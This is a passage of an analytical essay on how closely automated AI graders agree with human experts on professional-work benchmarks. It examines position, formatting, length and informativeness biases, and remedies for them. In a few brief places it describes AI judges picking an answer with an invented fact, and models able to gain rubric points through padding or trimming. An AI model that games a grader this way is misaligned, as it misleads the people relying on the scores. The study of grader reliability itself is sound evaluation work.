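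More verdicts on the same deliverables could show which account is closer to the truth. Three per deliverable are too few, because both accounts predict that three experts will be unanimous 56.5% of the time. With ten experts, the predictions differ. If experts make random errors, about eight of the ten should typically give the right verdict. If they differ in taste, the ten should be unanimous on some deliverables and split evenly on others. OpenAI could also ask the same experts to judge the same pair again some months later, since people tend to keep their tastes but don't always repeat their errors.

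The choice of experts matters more when tastes differ. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found this with 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary. An AI judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A single crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other four, which suggests that the crowdworkers were consistently rating something different from what the experts were rating, rather than being careless. The experts' own scores predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

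Narayanan notes that the usual correction for noisy annotators would not have revealed a problem, because both panels were reliable. Using a judge 64 times larger didn't help either, because its agreement with the crowd stayed near zero while its agreement with the experts rose steeply. The experts had seen one another's first ratings before giving their final ones, which may account for part of the difference between the panels.

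GDPval's experts have more in common than these two groups do, since they all work in the occupation they judge. They are also mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada, and they produce such work rather than receive it as clients. The grader's 66% is its agreement with this panel, which OpenAI hired, and a panel of clients might agree with each other just as often yet choose different deliverables from the experts.

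### Agreeing on verdicts and agreeing on models

Most people who use GDPval want to know which model is better, and care little about single verdicts. A grader can be poor at single verdicts but good at ranking models, or the reverse.

Random errors shrink the differences between models. If a grader reverses verdicts at random and is right with probability *g*, then

measured win rate = 50% + (2*g* − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

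With *g* = 0.75, every win rate moves halfway to 50%. Models with true win rates of 30% and 60% would be measured at 40% and 55%. The better model still leads, but the gap is half as wide, so a tester needs about four times as many comparisons to detect it. A tester who knows the grader's error rate can correct for the shrinkage.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose that experts prefer model A's work to the professional's in 50% of tasks and model B's in 45%. One automated grader reverses a quarter of the experts' verdicts at random. Another matches the experts on every verdict for A, but a bias toward some feature of B's style gives B ten extra wins in every hundred tasks.

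| | Experts | Grader with random errors | Grader that favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's win rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B's win rate | 45% | 47.5% | 55% |
| Agreement with the experts' verdicts | – | 75% | 95% |

The grader with 75% agreement ranks the models correctly, while the one with 95% agreement does not. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found the same problem. One compared 48 versions of AI judges and found that a judge can be good at single verdicts but bad at ranking systems, or the reverse. Another proved that bias can make even a highly accurate judge rank systems incorrectly.

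*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes one bias that more grading can't remove, a preference for whichever answer the judge reads first. In *Reliability without Validity*, two judges in commercial use gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again but still had a severe bias of this kind. A judge's individual scores can also be close to those of human graders but higher or lower than theirs on average. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 40% of the automated scores were within ten percentage points of a human's, compared with 46.7% between two humans, but the automated scores were 6.4 points higher on average.

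The simple model of errors can suggest whether random errors or bias matter more in OpenAI's grader. Experts gave GPT-5 at low reasoning effort a score of about 33%, counting ties as half a win. Their own errors also pull scores towards 50%, so under the model GPT-5's true score would be about 24%, and a grader that was right 75% of the time would give it 37%. OpenAI's grader gave it 47.3%. Random errors would therefore explain only about four of the 14 points between the experts' score and the grader's. The other ten would have to come from a bias towards GPT-5's work, or from better deliverables, since the Inspect Evals team had given GPT-5 different tools.

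### What the margin of error covers

Patwardhan and colleagues publish 95% confidence intervals with their agreement rates, calculated by resampling. The tasks stay the same each time, but for each deliverable a computer draws new sets of verdicts at random, with repeats allowed, from those OpenAI collected and recalculates the agreement. The spread of the results gives the interval.

The intervals therefore account for chance variation in the verdicts OpenAI collected on these deliverables, but not in which tasks were included. That may be good enough for a grader that will only mark these tasks. Anyone who wants to predict how the grader would do on next year's tasks, or on their own company's work, needs a wider interval. Singh and colleagues resample whole tasks and get a range of 94.7% to 97.6% for their grader, and Narayanan likewise resamples whole news articles with all their summaries.

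OpenAI hasn't published the agreement rate for each task, so the margin of error on the 65.7% is a guess. If agreement varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin for 208 tasks would be about 2.7 points either way. The five-point gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other would probably vary less, because a task that divides the experts tends to lower both rates.

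## How does agreement vary with the kind of work and the criterion?

OpenAI's 66% agreement rate is an average over 44 occupations for judgments of which of two deliverables is better. Other teams ask their graders narrower questions, such as whether a report gives the right figure or whether a patent's claims are strong. One would expect graders to agree with experts almost perfectly on the figure and much less on the claims. Most of the evidence supports this, but the studies measure agreement so differently that only comparisons within a single study can reliably test it.

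### When the criterion contains the answer

The highest agreement comes from MKA, Google DeepMind's benchmark of visual professional tasks. For each of 50 tasks, Singh and colleagues took one deliverable from a leading AI model. Three experts in the field, who did not know which model had done the work, independently graded each criterion pass or fail and wrote down their reasons. The automated grader went through the same criteria three times.

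Two experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of the criteria (kappa 0.996), compared with 96.2% for the grader (kappa 0.91).

Professionals rarely agree this closely. They did here because MKA's rubric criteria contain the answers, so the experts didn't have to decide what a good answer would look like. The grader also agreed closely with the experts without seeing the input files they had, which suggests that the rubrics alone contain nearly everything a grader needs.

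The choice of criteria also affects agreement. The experts graded only the 52% of MKA's criteria with a weight of 3 or more, and Singh and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to minor formatting checks. They also removed redundant passes from high-scoring tasks to keep a balance of passes and fails. This probably lowered raw agreement slightly, because the grader makes more mistakes on criteria that should be marked as fails. But it made the figure more informative, because a grader that passed everything would score lower.

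Rubrics don't always produce this level of agreement. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written financial research, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each and three AI graders applied rubric criteria to reports. Each analyst and each AI grader gave 4,052 verdicts. Two analysts agreed on 81.1% of verdicts (kappa 0.622), while an AI grader and an analyst agreed slightly more often, on 84.8% (kappa 0.694).

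The benchmark's developers wanted to know whether they could keep only the criteria on which all three AI graders agree. Dropping the 616 items on which the AI graders split would raise the analysts' agreement with each other by removing hard cases, but only from 81% to about 85%, still far below the 99.8% among MKA's experts. This estimate assumes that every verdict was a pass or a fail, so whenever the three analysts split, two of the three pairs disagree. Pairwise agreement of 81% then means that the analysts split on about 28% of all items, including 371 of the 616.

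Clearer wording may not be enough either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an AI model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which AI graders disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the graders then agreed more with one another (Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069), but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. An unambiguous criterion can lead every grader to the same wrong verdict. MKA's criteria are unambiguous, but they also contain answers that an expert worked out.

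### False passes and false fails

Singh and colleagues treat the majority verdict of the three experts as correct. By that standard, the grader was wrong on 3.8% of the criteria, or two to three criteria in a task of average length.

The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed (false passes), mostly because it was too lenient. It might give credit for the right value when the deliverable mentioned it but gave a different final value, or accept the right content without a required label. The grader failed 2.1% of the criteria that the experts passed (false fails), often because it was too literal and rejected wording that the experts accepted as equivalent.

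These rates show how the grader distorts a score. If a deliverable truly meets a share *p* of its criteria, the grader will on average report

measured share = 0.979*p* + 0.071(1 − *p*)

The grader overrates work that deserves less than about 77% and slightly underrates better work. It gives 52.5% to a deliverable that deserves 50%, and 88.8% to one that deserves 90%. A 20-point gap between two models therefore shrinks to about 18 points.

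That does little harm when models' scores are far apart, but the leading models' scores are close. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% on MKA and Gemini 4 Carbon 71.9%. If the false-pass rate were five points higher for one of them, its score would rise by about 1.4 points, as much as the gap between them. The study is too small to rule this out, since even the overall false-pass rate has a 95% interval of 3.6% to 11.4%.

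### Lawyers with a rubric and without one

In law, *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both ways of grading on the same 30 assignments. These were the kind that large US law firms handle, such as outlining a reply brief or making an indemnification clause more favourable to a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate, following instructions on how much depth, precision and judgment to aim for at each level.

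The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, and GPT-5.4 graded the same work in both ways. The table shows how often the answer from the higher quality level won.

| Method | Lawyers | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 66.9% | 59.9% |
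| Rubric scores | 54.2% | 42.7% |

With the rubric, GPT-5.4 picked the better answer less often than a coin toss would. The rubrics subtract points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material, and GPT-5.4's deductions cancelled out the extra points that the better answers earned. When the lawyers applied the same criterion to answers from two quality levels, they gave both answers the same points about three-quarters of the time. Two graders could therefore agree on most criteria and still learn little about which answer was better.

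Yang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels with the lawyers' ranking on each task, using a rank correlation (1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other). The average was 0.375 for pairwise comparison and 0.200 for rubric scores. With only three levels to rank, chance can easily move an average over 30 tasks by 0.25, so the gap between the two methods may not be real. The gap was wider for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 0.611 for pairwise comparison and 0.242 for rubric scores.

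Surprisingly, the smaller model matched the lawyers' preferences better, possibly because, like them, it favored visible features. A simple statistical model that used only features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices fairly well, the lawyers' moderately well and GPT-5.4's hardly at all.

Length also complicates the comparison between the two methods, because the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. When 12 of the lawyers later judged 300 pairs again, with a new version of the weaker answer that was longer than the excellent one, they preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. Pairwise comparison may therefore owe part of its advantage to length, though this doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because some of the extra length may have been useful analysis.

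The lawyers were inconsistent too. Pairs of lawyers favoured the same quality level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually read different versions of the answers. That is very close to the rate expected if each lawyer independently picked the better level two times in three. Pooling 11 to 23 preferences for each comparison made up for this, giving a combined ranking whose correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908.

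### Experts comparing whole documents

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied long, cited reports that AI systems write to answer computer science questions. Five experts ranked three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and the rankings covered 600 pairs from six systems. Two experts judged each pair. The automated grader scores each report separately on its coverage of the necessary points, its relevance and two aspects of its citations. The report with the higher average wins, unless the scores are close enough to count as a tie.

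Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs, and the grader matched an expert on 51.6%. These figures are much lower than GDPval's, but the two studies score ties differently. When one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner, Hwang and colleagues count a complete disagreement, while OpenAI gives half credit. Hwang and colleagues say that half credit would raise the experts' agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right, because the experts disagreed on 45% of the pairs, so half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%. Giving these cases full credit could produce the published 82.9%. If they did that, half credit would give about 69%, close to the 71% among GDPval's experts.

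The grader was better at ranking systems than individual reports. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.40 for the six systems and 0.25 for single reports. Much of the disagreement about systems came from Elicit, whose reports the experts liked less than the grader did. The researchers had put all reports into the same format, which may have hurt Elicit's. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rose to 0.70. However, six systems form only 15 pairs, and swapping a single pair changes the correlation by 0.13.

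Agreement also depended on which systems were compared. When Hwang and colleagues kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system, agreement rose substantially, both between experts and between the grader and the experts. Simply including some bad work can therefore raise the agreement measured in a benchmark.

Agreement may also depend on how well the experts know the topic. The grader matched 65.0% of their preferences when they judged reports on questions close to their field, but 57.3% when they wrote the questions themselves on topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI graders resemble a general researcher more than a specialist. That is plausible, but the two figures come from 60 and 75 pairs, so chance could easily explain the difference.

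*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated grader on GDPval. The grader, a small, cheap model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was given the rubric and source files and compared deliverables by GLM 5.2 with those of professionals. In a blind review of 32 randomly chosen comparisons, experts agreed with the grader on 23 (71.9%).

This is higher than the 66% for OpenAI's specially trained grader, but the sample is far too small to show that the cheap grader is better. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%, so it could be much worse or much better. The scoring also differs. Zeinali and colleagues merged wins and ties into one category, so they counted full agreement when the grader called a tie and the expert preferred GLM's work. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 320 comparisons, at a cost of roughly $28,000 by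 GDPval's estimate of $86 a review.

### Why 96% on a rubric can't be compared with 66% on pairs

The same grader could produce both a figure like MKA's 96% and one like GDPval's 66%, so the gap does not necessarily mean that Google DeepMind's grader is far better than OpenAI's.

Suppose that a rubric has 71 criteria of equal weight, and that two deliverables truly meet 52 and 50 of them. Suppose also that a grader makes independent errors at the rates found on MKA, misjudging 7.1% of the criteria that should fail and 2.1% of those that should pass. It will be right on about 96% of the criteria, but if it picks the better deliverable by comparing totals, it will be wrong about one time in five, counting half of any ties as wrong. If the deliverables differ by one criterion, it will be wrong about one time in three, and if they differ by ten, almost never.

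Pairwise agreement depends on how close the deliverables are in quality, while agreement on criteria hardly does. Even a careful grader will have low agreement with experts in a pairwise study of closely matched work.

Rubrics also hide a disagreement that shows up in pairwise comparison. Two engineers may agree that one report contains a wrong tolerance and the other is badly organised, but disagree about which they would rather send to a client. On MKA, the task writer decides this in advance by weighting each criterion. The experts who check the grader don't have to say whether they would have chosen the same weights, so their 99.8% agreement doesn't cover the weighting.

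Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can't fix either of these problems. MKA's 0.91 and the estimate of about 0.22 for GDPval's grader still come from different tasks.

### Does agreement fall as criteria get harder to check?

Patent drafting gives the clearest support for the idea. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score patent drafts from 1 to 10 on five qualities, averaging five runs. A patent attorney scored 22 of the same drafts. The correlations below measure how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

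| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Grader's average score minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0.825 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure strength | 0.624 | +3.41 |
| Filing readiness | 0.207 | +1.57 |
| Claim strength | 0.103 | +0.06 |
| Prosecution resilience | 0.042 | +1.58 |
| Overall (average of the five) | 0.717 | +1.85 |

On patents, automated graders' scores correlate highly with experts' scores for the figures, but the correlations are near zero for claim strength and prosecution resilience. This fits the idea that agreement is higher on criteria a grader can check directly than on those that require forecasts. A grader can check many aspects of the figures, such as whether the labels match the text and whether every important version of the invention has a drawing. To judge claim strength, it has to predict whether a competitor could design around the claims, and to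 judge prosecution resilience, how the application would fare against a patent examiner's objections.

The low figure for claim strength overstates the grader's disagreement with the attorney. Their scores differed by only 0.32 points on average, so both must have given nearly the same score to every draft. With so little difference between drafts, small random variations decide the ranking. On disclosure strength, by contrast, the grader ranked the drafts fairly well but scored them more than three points too high on a ten-point scale.

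The study is also small. If the 22 drafts were independent, the 95% intervals would be −0.33 to 0.50 for claim strength and 0.42 to 0.87 for the overall score. The real uncertainty is larger because several drafts can describe the same invention. The study also used only one attorney, and a second might have disagreed with the first as much as the grader did.

A low correlation can be misleading, as a study of management advice shows. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI advice from 1 to 5 and gave nearly everything high marks. The average correlation between two experts was only 0.158. The AI grader's correlation with the average of all 16 was much higher, but a high correlation is easier to reach against an average, which removes most of the individual noise. A single expert compared with the average of the other 15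 would reach about 0.34.

The best-controlled comparison comes from outside professional work. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had the same five AI graders and three people rate the same answers to questions about culture, changing only the rubric. When they rated the quality of the answer, the correlation between an AI grader and a person was 0.418, which was 88% of the correlation between two people. On two more subjective rubrics, the correlation between an AI grader and a person was about half as high, at 58% and 66% of the correlation between two people on the same rubrics. These percentages imply that people also agreed less with one another on the subjective rubrics, but the AI graders' agreement with them fell further, so differences in taste explain only part of the drop.

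*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a legal study, found the opposite order. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored AI-written appeal judgments for Chinese court cases, and four legal experts reviewed 50 of them. The model's rank correlation with the experts was 0.770 on the verdict, 0.710 on logical reasoning, 0.630 on the use of the law and 0.453 on the facts.

The result for the verdict is easy to explain because the grader was working from a known answer. It had to give zero to any draft that upheld a ruling the real court had overturned, or the reverse. The criterion for facts is harder to check than it sounds because it doesn't list the facts and new evidence that a draft should capture. Appeal judgments in the dataset average more than 5,700 Chinese characters, so there are many details to miss. The high correlation on reasoning is harder to explain in this way. Perhaps both the grader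 and the experts marked down the reasoning when they saw that the verdict was wrong. With 50 cases, the difference between reasoning and facts could also be partly chance.

An overall score can be easier to agree on than the narrower scores behind it, because it is often their sum or average, and combining them cancels some of the errors. In *iRULER* (2026), an essay-marking study, agreement between an AI grader and two experienced teachers, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.88 on the total score but only 0.53 to 0.73 on single criteria. The patent grader's overall correlation of 0.717 probably has a similar explanation, along with large differences between drafts in their figures and disclosure. This explanation does not apply when a lawyer reads two briefs and picks one, because no formula combines the parts.

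In these studies, automated graders agree closely with experts when an expert has already written the answer into the criterion. Otherwise, agreement varies widely, and whether a criterion is labelled factual or subjective predicts it poorly. A tester who wants to rely on a grader to judge claim strength or legal reasoning therefore has to measure agreement on that criterion, using several experts and work that varies enough in quality to rank.

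## Do automated graders reward polish and length over substance?

A grader's taste for polish is a bias only if it exceeds the experts' own. Polish means formatting, layout and fluent style, and professionals value all three, so a grader that ignored them would often get the experts' verdicts wrong. The same applies to length. The bias is the difference between two shares:

bias = how often the grader picks the more polished (or longer) work − how often experts pick it

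If experts pick the longer of two reports 60% of the time and a grader picks it 75% of the time, the grader has a length bias of 15 percentage points. A grader that also picks the longer one 60% of the time has no length bias, even if it often picks the wrong report.

### How much experts care about format

GDPval's experts cared a lot about format. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' written reasons for why models lost to the human professionals. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, although it had the fewest problems with following instructions. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions.

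Appearance may have decided which model came first. Claude Opus 4.1, which won overall, stood out for its document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for its accuracy. Claude also did best on every type of file, while GPT-5 did best when the deliverable was plain text. But plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, which could also explain that difference. The researchers also assigned only one reason to each loss, so some of the work that lost on formatting may have had weaker content too.

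The prompt that helped raise GPT-5's win rate with experts by 5 points was largely about layout. GPT-5 had to look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read, and repeat all the checks after each repair. The prompt also included instructions to write concisely and check the files against the request, so better layout probably explains only part of the gain.

### Matched answers with and without markdown

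*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolated formatting bias by varying only the formatting of answers to 50 chat questions on subjects such as maths, coding and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced two versions of each answer with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. Five AI judges compared the two versions in both orders. Because an AI model wrote both versions, a separate bias toward AI-written text can't explain the results.

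Two people also compared 30 of the pairs.

| | Picked markdown | Picked prose | Called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

Four of the five judges preferred markdown far more than the people did. Llama's 73% understates its preference because it called several ties and picked markdown in 22 of the 23 cases where it did choose. GPT-4o matches the people almost exactly if each tie counts as half a choice.

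The human check is small. One of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance. The margin of error on their 57% is about 13 points, so the true figure could be as high as 70%, which would still be well below the figures for the two Gemini judges and Claude. More seriously, the two people were not chosen as experts in the subjects, and specialists might care more or less than they did about headings and lists.

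The judges' preference for markdown also varied by subject. Claude picked markdown every time for maths and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. If so, part of the judges' preference is legitimate, but 30 pairs are too few to compare judges with people in each subject. The judges are also older models, since Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, long before graders such as GPT-6 Luna, which Google DeepMind uses for MKA.

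### What the remedies changed

Soumik tested eight remedies and gives the main results for four. The table shows how each one changed accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the five judges. The ordinary pairs are 400 comparisons of chat answers that people had already judged. In the trick pairs, one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal.

| Remedy | Ordinary pairs | Trick pairs |
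|---|---|---|
| Ask twice with the order swapped, and call a tie if the verdicts differ | +2.1 | −6.1 |
| Score five criteria before choosing | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Reason step by step before choosing | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| All three together | +4.7 | −4.6 |

The averages combine very different results. The combined remedy raised Claude's accuracy on ordinary pairs by 11.5 points but had no measurable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Swapping the order of the answers lowers accuracy on trick pairs because it produces ties where one answer is always better. The extra ties helped on ordinary pairs because people called a tie 24% of the time, while most of the automated judges did so only about 4% of the time.

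Higher accuracy did not necessarily mean less bias. Soumik measures the preference for markdown as the share of markdown choices minus the share of prose choices, so 0 is neutral and 1 means markdown every time. The combined remedy barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, from 0.76 to 0.74, and raised Claude's from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini's score to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49, but both judges still strongly favoured markdown. Swapping the order changed the scores by 0.06 at most.

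Step-by-step reasoning also increased the judges' preference for long answers. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash pad short answers without adding facts, then scored the judges' preference for the longer versions on the same scale. Without any remedy, the scores ranged from +0.44 for Llama to −0.12 for Claude and averaged 0.18. The average rose to 0.30 with step-by-step reasoning and to 0.33 with the combined remedy. A tester who uses one of these prompts to reduce a formatting bias could therefore end up with a larger length bias. No people judged the padded answers, so it is unclear how much of this preference they would share.

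The judges did usually prefer longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

### Longer or more informative?

Long answers usually contain more information, so a grader that seems to reward length may actually be rewarding detail. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tried to separate the two with questions about images. One question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly explained that the picture didn't show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The AI judge picked the answer with the invented name, although the same model answered that the name wasn't visible when asked the question directly.

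They measure length bias as a difference in accuracy, where accuracy is how often the judge picks the answer that people preferred:

length bias = accuracy when people prefer the longer answer − accuracy when people prefer the shorter one

Informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o decided which answer was more informative, without seeing the image and with instructions to ignore correctness. As a judge, GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a bias of 59 percentage points.

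A judge can show a bias on this measure without favoring a feature more often than people do. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the pairs. A judge that picked the more informative answer at random 68% of the time would agree with people in 68% of the cases where they preferred that answer and in 32% of the others, so its informativeness bias would be 36 points. The last column of the table shows how often each judge picked the more informative answer, calculated from its published accuracy.

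| AI judge | Length bias | Informativeness bias | Picked the more informative answer (people: 68%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.9 | 59.0 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 26.7 | 52.9 | 79% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 25.8 | 47.1 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.9 | 40.6 | 74% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19.3 | 29.5 | 66% |

GPT-4o still picked the more informative answer 14 points more often than people did, but Phi-4 picked it slightly less often. Phi-4's informativeness bias of 29.5 points therefore comes from inaccurate grading rather than from favoring detail more than people do. The difference in accuracy still shows where the errors fall. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o did much worse than chance.

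The human baseline also partly reflects the researchers' own judgment, because Zou and colleagues corrected human verdicts they thought were mistaken. In one such case, people had chosen a long, self-contradictory answer over a short one. Detail sometimes misleads people too, and correcting those cases makes the automated graders look more biased by comparison.

To remove the effect of length, the researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness until the two lengths were within five words of each other. The informativeness bias then fell from 59 points to 44.6 with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 40.6 to 33.7 with Gemini. Most of the bias remained when the lengths nearly matched, so a penalty for long answers would not remove it.

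A remedy called BIRCH worked better. It has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into one, and then compare the original answers with the merged one. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, its length bias fell from 32.9 to 20.3 points, and its informativeness bias fell to 44.8. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison in the one model the researchers timed. For professional work, the equivalent would be a grader that checks each deliverable against the reference files before comparing the deliverables.

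### Evidence against a large length effect

A study of polymer chemistry found hardly any link between length and score. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score three models' answers from 1 to 7. The correlations between word count and score were 0.03, 0.11 and 0.15 for the three models. Even at the highest correlation, length accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores. GPT-5's answers with the top score averaged 92 words, while those that scored 5 averaged 255.

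These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare answers to different questions. Some questions need one word and others need a paragraph, and a one-word answer can get anything from a 1 to a 7 depending on whether it is correct. Both the best and the worst answers tended to be short, a pattern that a correlation doesn't show. A judge could score the longer of two answers to the same question higher every time and still produce a correlation near zero. The study does rule out a judge that simply gives long answers high scores.

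Mohanty and colleagues also had people rate some of the answers. On the study's own test questions, the judge's average scores were within a quarter of a point of the human ratings on a five-point scale. On questions from other sources, the judge overrated GPT-4o's answers by 1.14 points. Mohanty and colleagues do not say whether length or style contributed to the overrating.

There may also be no single correct weight for length. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity, correctness and detail. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one of the public datasets they used and less wordy in another. A judge that always gave length the same weight would therefore look biased in opposite directions on the two datasets.

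Cao and colleagues' results suggest that judges often see the same qualities but weigh them differently. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's observations but learned new weights for the 87 qualities from the verdicts in each dataset, which raised average agreement with those verdicts from 66.5% to 72.0%. In principle, a tester could use experts' verdicts in the same way to teach a grader how much layout matters. But new weights can't help a grader that overlooks an error, and judges who picked different winners agreed only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate.

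Experts may also be more sensitive to length than a good automated grader. In the legal study JUDGMENTBENCH, the lawyers' preferences followed surface features such as word count more closely than GPT-5.4's did. If that holds elsewhere, GPT-5.4's length bias relative to experts could be negative.

### Adjusting a score for length

Rubric scores can reward length even if the grader makes no mistakes, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, has this problem. A model writes the next reply in each conversation, and an AI judge checks it against a rubric written by physicians. The headline score therefore includes a correction for length. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in which the benchmarking company describes how it runs its tests, gives the rate as 2.99 percentage points for every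 500 characters above or below 2,000:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians, uses 1.47 points instead of 2.99.

| | Characters | Raw score | Adjusted at 2.99 | Adjusted at 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reply | 4,000 | 62% | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| Short reply | 1,500 | 52% | 55.0% | 53.5% |

The long reply scores ten points higher before the adjustment. At HealthBench's rate, the short reply scores five points higher, but at the lower rate the long reply still leads. The choice of rate can therefore change which model ranks higher.

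The length adjustment deducts about three points from a HealthBench score for an extra 500 characters, which discourages a model from mentioning everything that a physician might have listed. But the deduction is the same whether the extra text repeats earlier points or warns about a dangerous drug interaction that the rubric's writer didn't think of. A model can also gain points by cutting text that a patient would have found useful, if no criterion covers it. Artificial Analysis publishes the raw score and the average reply length too, so readers can see how much the adjustment matters.

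Polish has no obvious unit of measurement, so it needs a different solution. One option is to score it separately, as another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, does with presentation.

### Chat answers and professional files

None of these studies measures a grader's bias towards polish in a finished spreadsheet or slide deck. Almost all of the measurements come from chat answers or other short texts. Soumik and HealthBench used chat answers, Zou and colleagues used answers to questions about images, Mohanty and colleagues used answers to chemistry questions, and *JudgeProfile* used pairs of answers from public datasets. The lawyers in JUDGMENTBENCH judged professional work, but as text. GDPval used professional files, but it shows only what experts dislike, not whether graders penalize it more or less than experts do.

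Automated graders could instead give polish too little weight when they judge files. A chat judge receives the markdown directly, but a file grader can miss display faults that an expert would see at once, such as the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs. A grader that missed them would overrate GPT-5, whose work lost mainly because of formatting.

A test like Soumik's would settle the direction of the bias. Experts and a grader could each choose between two copies of the same workbook, one neatly formatted and one plain, and the difference between their choices would be the bias. The answer matters most to developers who train models against a grader, because training would amplify the bias in either direction.

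### How polish can hide errors

Polish does the most harm when it distracts a grader from a serious mistake. The judge in the park example could see that the picture didn't show a name but still picked the answer with an invented one. A rubric may not help, because a fluent legal memo can contain every required point and still include an invented fact that no criterion covers.

Win rates also don't measure how bad an error is, since a dangerous mistake and a correct report with ugly slides can each count as one loss. When Patwardhan and colleagues had new experts review GPT-5's losses, the experts most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

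Lawyers appear to treat invented facts as far more serious than other faults. Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, ran studies of which responses experts preferred. Artificial Analysis reports that when two responses were otherwise comprehensive, the experts named hallucinations (false or invented statements) as a main factor in their choice. It does not say how many experts took part or how often a hallucination changed their preference.

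In response, Artificial Analysis and Harvey changed the scoring of Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 private legal tasks. Three AI judges check the deliverables for each task against a rubric, with a median of 55 criteria per task. In version 1.1, a task's score is the share of judges that pass every criterion, but it drops to zero if the work contains a material hallucination. For example, a memo that meets every criterion but gives the wrong end date for a lease would score zero if the hallucination check found the error and rated it as material.

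The check has two stages. One AI judge lists statements that may be false and quotes the evidence. A second checks the list against the same documents and can uphold, dismiss or merge flags, or change their severity. This protects models from losing all credit because of a mistaken flag. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol for the check after comparing it with alternatives. Minor hallucinations appear in the published results but don't affect the score.

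The check only compares the work with the case documents. It looks for statements that contradict the documents, content wrongly attributed to them, and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in them. It doesn't cover citations of case law or statutes, so only the rubric could catch an invented court ruling.

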